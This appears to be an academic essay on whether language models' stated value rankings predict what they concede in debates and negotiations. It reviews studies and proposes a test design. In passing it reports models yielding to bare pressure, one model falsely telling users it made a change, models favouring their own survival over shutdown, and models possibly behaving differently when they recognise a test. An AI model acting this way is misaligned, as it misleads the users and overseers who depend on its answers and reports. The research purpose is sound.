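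Comparing a model's first answer with its last assumes that the first one expressed its view. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) question this assumption in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. They had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and give probabilities for their top five candidates. In each of five further rounds, every copy read its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities.

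If agents only averaged their opinions, no probability could rise above the highest starting value. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, however, the probability of the correct disease climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any copy had started. Pokharel and Dantu explain such cases by a hidden anchor, an unstated belief that keeps pulling on an agent's answers. It has nothing to do with the opening anchor in a price negotiation. Their rule for updating a probability is

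new = old + a × (neighbour − old) + b × (anchor − old),

where a is the strength of the neighbour's influence and b that of the anchor. Suppose that an agent and its neighbour both start at 0.60, and that the agent's hidden anchor is 0.95. The neighbour has no effect, because the two agree. With b at 0.34, the average estimate for Llama, the agent still moves to 0.72.

If moral verdicts worked this way, a questionnaire would measure a model's starting position but not the position it moves toward. But the evidence for hidden anchors is thin. The researchers fitted the rule to two runs of each case and used it to predict the changes in a third. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for rules without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better than those rules, and for gpt-oss-20b, it did worse than always predicting the average change. A simpler explanation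 for rising confidence is that an agent may become surer of its diagnosis when another agent agrees. The study also covered only ten medical cases, and nobody has shown that the inferred anchors correspond to anything inside the models.

Even when nobody disagrees with a model, its replies can fail to reflect its stated values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each one, they asked a model whether good advice would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. The model then replied to the person, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning, and two judge models recorded which values the reply encouraged or discouraged.

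The researchers scored the match between the two profiles on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels get about 0.3. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it replied directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. On a sample of about 500 requests, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.48 to 0.43) and Qwen3 8B (from 0.44 to 0.40), but slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's score (from 0.48 to 0.50). Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that mentions a model's values without making its reply more faithful to them. For example, GPT-4o often mentioned power and achievement in its reasoning but then left them out of its advice.

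The scores probably make the gap look wider than it is. A reply to one person's problem has little room for ten values, and the scoring treats any value the reply doesn't mention as neutral. In a further experiment, a group of agents rewrote GPT-4o's replies to fit its stated profile, and the score still reached only 0.58, so expecting a perfect score was unrealistic. Still, the difference between 0.45 and 0.58 suggests that the models could have expressed more of their stated values than they did. The study tested single replies, so it covers how stated values carry over into dialogue but includes no concessions.

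### Persuasion and yielding

Defenders of the more flexible models can reply that a reasonable agent should revise a verdict after hearing a good argument. Training models never to change their verdicts would have drawbacks, and *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at updating on new evidence. On this view, Claude's revisions might show only that it responds to good arguments. They also wouldn't count as concessions, because a persuaded model now ranks its new verdict above its old one.

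The reply is right about what a revision can mean, so counting revisions can't show whether a model was persuaded or merely yielded. Persuasion should depend on the quality of the argument. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models only that experts or a majority favoured the other answer to a question, without giving any reasons. Under the strongest wording, the models abandoned about 37% of their answers to moral questions, whether the push was towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. On factual questions, they followed pushes towards the correct answer more often than pushes away from it (40% against 32%).

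Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. This part of their argument is weak, because the models' unaided moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which changes the models themselves should have regarded as improvements. The models also changed more than a third of their answers without being offered any reason. That finding does not depend on the benchmark, and it is good evidence of yielding. The rate ranged from about 11% for Llama 3.1 70B to 65% for GPT-4o mini, and all nine models are now old.

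Newer models seem harder to persuade. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. They recorded each model's own answer, then showed it an argument for a different point on the scale. When that point was up to two points away, the models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it, but they moved only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away. Arguments for distant positions might have been worse, so the researchers had another model rate every argument. Controlling for the ratings changed the effect of distance by only 3% to 19%.

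This result partly supports using a questionnaire to predict concessions, because a model's initial answer helped predict how far it would move even after controlling for the quality of the argument. But it also suggests that persuasion isn't the whole explanation, since a good argument shouldn't lose most of its force because its conclusion is far from the listener's initial view.

Wang and Koch also falsely told models that a position they had not favoured was their own previous answer. GPT-4o then preferred that position to its real one in 90% of trials, compared with 29% when the prompt instead said that some people found the position reasonable. After the false attribution, GPT-5.4 preferred the position in only 12% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%, though Qwen-3.7-Max still did so in 42%. Older models' inertia may therefore come partly from reading a statement labelled as their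 own, whether or not it reflects their judgement. GPT-4.1's strong inertia may be of this kind, and newer models may have less of it.

Group pressure still moves some of the newer models. When three other agents all argued against a model's position, the five more capable models that Wang and Koch tested gave it up in 41.5% of trials on average, and the two weaker ones in 91.5%. The more capable models generally held their position if even one of the three agents took their side. Pressure may not be the only reason for this difference, because three opponents may offer more good arguments than two. An audience adds no arguments, yet *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public.

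The most telling evidence in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates comes from speaking order. In a simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 sees Claude's explanation only after giving its own verdict, and it almost never changes that verdict. In a sequential debate, it sees the same kind of explanation before answering and nearly always agrees. If the strength of Claude's arguments explained this agreement, GPT-4.1 should have changed its verdict more often in the simultaneous debates. Although it has its own explanation to weigh against Claude's by then, a model that responded mainly to reasons would reach similar verdicts in either order. Much of GPT-4.1's agreement therefore looks like yielding, and some of its firmness looks like commitment to its earlier verdict.

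If a debate persuades a model, the change should also last after the debate ends. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and on requests that raise safety concerns. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In related tasks that required an action, usually choosing a tool, both models changed their choices in about 40% of cases. The changes therefore extended to actions, though not in proportion to the changes in stated answers. When one model tried to persuade another in a further test, stated answers shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on.

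However, Geng and colleagues repeated the questions with the debate still in the context, so the models may still have been going along with their opponent. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that even when no one tried to steer a model, the values it expressed strongly in its first reply weakened over later turns and moved towards the user's.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) questioned agents in private after every round of a ten-agent discussion in which some agents kept asserting a false answer to a factual question. The other agents gave the false answer more often in private than in public. With three agents pushing it, the rest gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. A transcript can therefore understate how much a model has conceded. The result might not hold for moral judgements, and because the private questions included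 the recent discussion, the answers don't show that the agents were permanently persuaded.

Putting the argument alone into a fresh context, without the opponent, its verdict or its repeated demands, would help show whether the model was persuaded or yielded. If the model still changes its verdict, the argument was probably responsible, whereas if it changes only when another agent is there to insist, it yielded. None of these debate studies made that comparison. A completely fresh context would be less informative because it would remove the argument along with the discussion. A conversation doesn't alter the model itself, so its original verdict would be expected to return whether it had been persuaded or had yielded.

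## How to test the link directly, and what a mismatch would show

No published study appears to have run the direct test in full, so the following design is a proposal. *Moral Choice and Collective Reasoning*, a student project by Amangeldi, DellaMaria and colleagues, comes closest. It had eighteen models choose which of two groups of AI models to save from permanent shutdown. Five models then debated such choices 400 times, with no assigned payoff. In the forced-choice questions, Grok models saved themselves most often and Claude models were the most inclined to save others. In the debates, Grok 4.1 changed its position at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 25% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.1.

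This apparent link between answers and concessions rests on a handful of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to save itself in only about 30% of debates and still rarely changed its position, so a model that puts little weight on its own survival may be hard to persuade. Amangeldi and colleagues did not fit utilities or check whether a model held out longer on the choices it had made most consistently. They also told the debaters to aim for consensus, which gave every model a reason to yield regardless of its preferences.

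### Eliciting the utilities

Suppose a model holds four jobs, and another agent, which has none, asks for some of them. There are 16 ways to divide the jobs, and failure to agree is a seventeenth outcome. These outcomes form 136 pairs, so asking about every pair twenty times takes only 2,720 queries. Each option in a query should specify who does which job, and the no-deal option should specify what happens next.

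Four jobs allow few comparisons, so researchers would repeat the procedure with perhaps thirty sets of jobs. Each set should include some jobs with widely different utilities, because the questionnaire predicts little about near-ties. It should also include some jobs whose ranking varies between models. A second questionnaire, with new wording and the option of declining to choose, would show how much the utilities depend on the format.

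All of this has to happen in fresh contexts, separate from the negotiations. The researchers should record their predictions before the first negotiation, because afterwards they could easily explain almost any concession as fitting a ranking.

### Running the negotiations

The negotiation prompt states who holds which job and what happens if the parties don't agree. It also states that the model will carry out the agreed terms, but it doesn't specify what the model should want.

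Leaving out the goal may be difficult. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 negotiations in which one agent tried to raise money from another that held $100. They told every holder to keep as much as possible, and they acknowledge that differences between holders may partly reflect how strongly each model follows that instruction. With a neutral prompt, which they did not try, a model might treat the other agent as a user and grant everything. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pressed seven models to change their answers to exam questions, and Llama 3.3 70B gave in to mistaken users in 96% to 100% of conversations. If a model concedes every job, there is no variation for a ranking to predict, so pilot runs should adjust the demands until models concede roughly half the time.

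The other agent should at first be a script. Zhang and colleagues fix their counterpart's limits, urgency and rules of behaviour so they can attribute differences in outcome to the tested agent. In this test, the script should also state its request and the offers it will accept. In some negotiations it asks for any one job and lets the model choose which. In others it asks for a particular job, picked at random so that requests don't systematically fall on the jobs the model ranks lowest.

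Another language model can then replace the script to check that the results hold in free dialogue. This change may matter less than expected. Sadab and colleagues found that the holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and the requester's identity for only 2%. These shares were 22% and 4% when they excluded three holders that never lost and two models they had trained to persuade. However, their requesters could offer nothing in return, and an agent with jobs to trade would have more leverage.

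Four features of the negotiation should vary independently of the model's ranking:

- the opening anchor, with a first request for one job or for three;
- the order in which the jobs come up;
- the side, with the model either holding the jobs or asking for them;
- the pressure, from a single polite request to repeated demands and claims of authority.

Basta and colleagues' experiment suggests how to measure the effect of pressure. They included a neutral condition in which the user only asked the model to double-check, and models abandoned correct answers in 0% to 21% of those conversations. Some reversals therefore happen without pressure, so a negotiation test needs the same baseline. The researchers also delivered messages of different strength in separate one-turn conversations. If pressure instead escalates within one dialogue, the strongest message always comes last, so its effect can't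 be separated from the effect of time.

Stronger wording made concessions reliably more likely in only one of the seven models, and less likely in two. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right, models facing escalating pressure over several turns were most likely to give in at the first challenge. If bargaining works similarly, many short negotiations would reveal more than a few long ones.

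A concession should count only if the model acts on it, for instance by using a tool to transfer the job. When Basta and colleagues had models work as customer-support agents, Ministral 8B falsely told verified users in 20% of cases that it had made a change. Someone scoring only the transcripts would have counted those claims as concessions.

In a further condition, the model speaks for a client who ranks the jobs either as the model does or in the opposite order. If the model's own utilities influence how it represents others, the client with the opposite ranking should get worse terms, relative to what each client wanted. The client's involvement has to stay fixed because it can affect the result. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compared 11,200 matched negotiations with and without a simulated user and found that an active user raised their side's payoff by 13.7% on average,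 while a user who sent only stock replies didn't raise it. An agent may also present a client's mild preference to the other side as a fixed limit, a tactic the study tracks, so firmness on a client's behalf is weak evidence of the model's own preferences.

A null result needs a positive control. Zhou and Ackerman's null result was informative because the same models wrote better when told to try harder. The control here is to put an invented ranking of the jobs in the prompt and tell the model to pursue it. If concessions don't follow even that ranking, the set-up can't detect the influence of an unstated ranking.

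### Repeating the questionnaire

After the negotiation, the researchers repeat the questionnaire both in a fresh context and with the negotiation still in the context. Answers from the fresh context should match the original ones apart from noise, while the other answers show whether the dialogue has changed the model's ranking. For a finer measurement, researchers can copy the conversation just before each offer and give the questionnaire to the copy, so that the original continues undisturbed.

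Averages over many conversations can hide changes in position. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) recorded models' self-reported positions before and after 480 debates, and the average gap between the two sides was 1.79 points both times. But the gap shrank by 1.26 points when two copies of a model called Luna debated each other, and it grew by 0.70 or 0.83 when Luna debated Gemini, depending on their roles. The analysis should therefore treat each pairing separately.

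### The regression

A logistic regression estimates how several factors together change the odds of an event. Here the event is that the model concedes a particular job at a particular turn:

log-odds of conceding = b₀ + b₁ × utility + b₂ × anchor + b₃ × turn + b₄ × pressure.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model concedes to the chance that it doesn't. At each turn, the data have one row for each job the model still holds, so a job drops out once the model has conceded it. Utility is how much the model would lose, in standard deviations, by giving up that job, given the others it still holds. The anchor is 1 if the opening request included the job and 0 otherwise. The equation includes turn number because models may grow more accommodating as they talk, whatever the topic. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that conversations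 between models drifted from debate towards affiliation.

If the elicited utilities predict concessions, b₁ is negative. Suppose it is −0.8, and everything else adds up to zero. The model then concedes a job one standard deviation above average 31% of the time, and a job one standard deviation below average 69% of the time. If repeated demands add 1.2, the figures rise to 60% and 88%. The ranking still affects the odds as much as before, but the model now gives up even the job it favours more often than not. Adding a term for utility multiplied by pressure would show whether pressure weakens the ranking's effect on concessions. If pressure cancelled that effect completely, the model would concede both jobs 77% of the time.

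The coefficients thus separate how readily a model concedes (b₀) from how selectively it does so (b₁). Basta and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's overall readiness to give in from its ability to give in mainly to users who are right. The distinction mattered when they told models to change an answer only for reasons that held up on re-examination. The share of conversations in which Llama gave in to mistaken users who claimed authority fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. An instruction to bargain firmly might likewise change b₀ without changing b₁.

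Rows from the same negotiation are not independent, and neither are negotiations over the same jobs. Standard errors should therefore be clustered by set of jobs, much as Basta and colleagues clustered theirs by question.

### Whose ranking predicts

Models share many preferences. Nearly all of them would presumably rank editing a novel above counting to a billion, so even if a model's own utilities predict its concessions well, another model's might do just as well. To check this, researchers should rerun the regression with another model's utilities in place of the model's own, and again with the average utilities of many models, excluding the one being tested.

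Utilities averaged across models are less noisy than a single model's, so they could predict that model's concessions better than its own utilities do, even if it follows its own ranking. The fairer comparison is with the utilities of one other model that answered the same number of questions. To test whether the model's own ranking adds predictive power to the shared one, researchers can include both in the same regression.

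This test is demanding because the distinctive part of a model's ranking is noisier than the ranking as a whole. Suppose a model's utilities correlate at 0.8 with the average. The average then accounts for 64% of their variance, leaving 36%. If 10% of the total is measurement noise, only 26% reflects real differences between this model and the others. The distinctive part is then about 72% signal (26/36), compared with 90% for the whole ranking. Choosing jobs on which the models disagree helps because it makes the distinctive part larger.

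### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect link between utilities and concessions would not produce a perfect correlation, because the measurements of both contain noise. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that would recur if somebody repeated it. The highest correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

√(reliability of utilities × reliability of concessions).

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the highest correlation we can expect to observe between them is √0.45, or about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.6.

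Both reliabilities are plausible guesses. The 0.9 is close to the agreement between the two rankings that Slama and colleagues elicited from each model. In Sadab and colleagues' tournament, about 48% of the variance in outcomes was not explained by either agent or by their matchup, so two games between the same agents in the same roles should correlate at roughly 0.5. Much of that consistency comes from differences between holders, some of which refuse nearly everything. Among games with the same holder, the requester and the matchup account for only about a tenth of the variance. A single model's concessions could therefore be much less reliable than 0.5, though they may depend more on which job is at stake than on who asks for it.

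Researchers can measure the reliability of a single run by running each negotiation several times. Averaging those runs also raises the highest correlation they could observe. If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of five has a reliability of 0.83, and the highest observable correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.87. If a study runs each negotiation only once and reports a weak correlation, the correlation may be weak mainly because single runs are noisy.

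### What the possible results would support

Suppose first that a model's own utilities predict its concessions better than another model's utilities do, and improve on predictions made from the average ranking alone. This would be good evidence that elicited utilities predict concessions, at least for outcomes of the kind tested. An auditor could then use a questionnaire to learn something about how a model will bargain.

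If only the ranking shared with similar models predicts concessions, the model follows an order of importance that could have come from any of them. The preferences peculiar to the model, which tend to worry auditors most, would have no visible effect on what it gives up. This conclusion requires enough data to detect the distinctive part of the ranking, which is smaller and noisier than the whole.

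Anchors might predict concessions better than utilities do, as Cosentino and colleagues found for price weights they had assigned. But the size of an anchor's effect depends partly on how extreme the experimenter makes it. A request for three jobs out of four will probably outweigh a slight preference between two of them in any negotiator. Whether b₁ stays negative under every anchor is more informative, because that would show that the ranking has a real but limited influence.

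The ranking may also change during the dialogue. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), only 31.5% of 300 sampled conversations kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth. Under direct questioning the models gave in gradually, whereas in debates they conceded the user's arguments from the start. The questionnaires given to copies of the conversation would show whether such changes come before or after a concession. If the ranking just before a concession predicts it better than the original ranking does, the model acts on preferences that the dialogue has altered. That would support the claim that elicited preferences predict concessions, but count against the claim that they are stable. If the ranking changes only after the concession, the model may be adjusting its answers to fit the concession it has already made.

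Finally, the same negotiation may end differently each time it is run. The questionnaire predicts this for jobs with nearly equal utilities. If the utilities are far apart, however, such variation is evidence against the claim that they predict concessions, provided that the model followed the invented ranking in the control condition.

### From a mismatch to "no stable values"

Suppose the experiment finds a clear mismatch. The argument that the model therefore has no stable values needs four premises:

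1. If the model has stable values that rank these outcomes, they influence what it concedes.
2. The questionnaire measures this ranking accurately.
3. Nothing else in the negotiation hides the influence of the values.
4. The model's concessions do not follow the elicited utilities, even after allowing for noise.

It follows that the model has no stable values that rank these outcomes. The argument is valid, but the experiment establishes only the mismatch. Anyone who still thinks the model has such values can reject one of the other premises instead.

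If values count as stable only when they explain behaviour and persist through changes of role and pressure, then it is true almost by definition that stable values influence concessions. That premise is safe, but it means a mismatch would show only that a model lacks stable values in this demanding sense. A person who always gives in to a pushy colleague may still care about what she gives up, and a model that concedes in the same way could still have stable values in the everyday sense.

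The conclusion also applies only to the outcomes tested. In Basta and colleagues' customer-support experiment, five of the seven models never changed an account without valid verification in 960 conversations each, although some of the five readily abandoned correct answers under pressure. This shows that yielding in one kind of task is a poor guide to yielding in another, but it isn't evidence of the models' own values, because the verification rule came from the prompt. A model that gives up its favourite job might still refuse to help build a weapon, however often someone asks.

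Defenders of stable values can reply that conceding may serve the model's values. A model may care more about the other agent's satisfaction, or about a friendly conversation, than about any job. The generous offers in the chip game of Qian and colleagues would fit this reply, but so would any other concession, so defenders need to make predictions in advance. The questionnaire could include the other agent's needs and the tone in which the talks end. A model that values pleasing its partner should also concede more to one that needs the job badly than to one that hardly cares, and should stop conceding when it would have to give up too much of what else it values. If it concedes equally in all these cases, a habit is the better explanation.

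Another reply is that a role can override values without removing them. Even a change of description may suggest a role. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on one underlying choice, and the rate of pro-social actions was 68.8% under a cooperative description and 4.3% under an instrumental one. To test the reply, researchers can give the questionnaire under the same role as the negotiation. If the answers then predict the concessions, the model has a ranking for each role. Stable values require more, namely one ranking that underlies all the roles, and that ranking should reappear when a role's influence weakens. There is some evidence that this can happen, though not always. In *Model vs. User*, models steered towards valuing power expressed that value for three or four turns. Under one steering method, they had returned by the seventh turn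 to universalism, which they favoured by default, but under another they stayed with power throughout.

The model may also bargain badly. The control condition tests for this if one of the rankings in the prompt is the model's own. If the model follows that ranking only when told to, it can bargain by the ranking but doesn't do so by default. If it fails in both cases, a comparison from Zhang and colleagues can help locate the fault. They compare an agent that has to infer the other side's situation with one that receives the best possible estimate and one that receives the facts. Any shortfall that remains when the agent has the facts comes from failing to act on them.

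Training experiments could separate values from bargaining habits more sharply. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals. As a holder, the model then gave away 83.5% of its money, up from 12.4% under the same instructions. Training a smaller model on transcripts of holders that always refused cut its losses from 94.8% to 1.0%. The researchers did not elicit utilities before and after training. If someone did and the utilities barely moved, that would show that concessions can change almost completely while the ranking stays the same. A mismatch would then be better evidence of how a model learned to respond to requests than of its values. If the utilities moved as well, it would be harder to maintain that habits of conceding are separate from values.

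The most serious reply is that the questionnaire may be at fault, because elicited preferences can depend on the format, as Buchanan and Foster and others found. Researchers can test this without the questionnaire by fitting a ranking to the concessions in half of the negotiations and using it to predict those in the other half, with different wording, anchors and pressure. If that works, the model has a stable ranking of the outcomes that the questionnaire missed, and a mismatch between answers and concessions would be no evidence against stable values. Abels and colleagues found something like this in games, where play in one game often helped predict play in another but the questionnaire did not.

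A mismatch is therefore strong evidence against stable values only if the model's concessions also fail to predict one another, the two questionnaires agree, and the model can follow a written ranking. Even then, the model may have a preference too weak to show under the pressure applied.

### From a match to stable values

If the utilities predict concessions well, this may show only that the model wrote as the same character in both settings, such as a considerate assistant. In Abels and colleagues' study, persona instructions alone produced much of this kind of consistency.

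If the character never changes, an auditor who wants to know how a deployed assistant will bargain doesn't need to know whether the model has the values or consistently acts them out. The distinction matters for the claim that the values are stable, because that claim covers changes of role. Researchers can test it by eliciting utilities from the model as an ordinary assistant and then having it negotiate as a hard-nosed broker. If the assistant's ranking still predicts part of what the broker gives up, a shared character is not enough to explain the match. Researchers can also ask a different model what a considerate assistant would concede. If those guesses predict the concessions as well as the tested model's own utilities do, researchers learn little about that model in particular from the match.

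A model may also recognise that it is being tested and try to appear consistent, or do what it thinks the researchers want, in both the questionnaire and the negotiation. Fresh contexts hide its earlier answers, but it may be able to guess them. Researchers could place the negotiation inside routine work, where dividing up jobs comes up naturally, and compare the result with an obviously artificial version. If the match between questionnaire and negotiation weakens as the setting becomes more realistic, the model's recognition of the test probably produced part of it. Researchers could also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, though finding none would prove little.

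Recognition can also hide a link that exists, since a model that believes the novel is made up for the test may hand it over at the first request even if it would have kept a real one.
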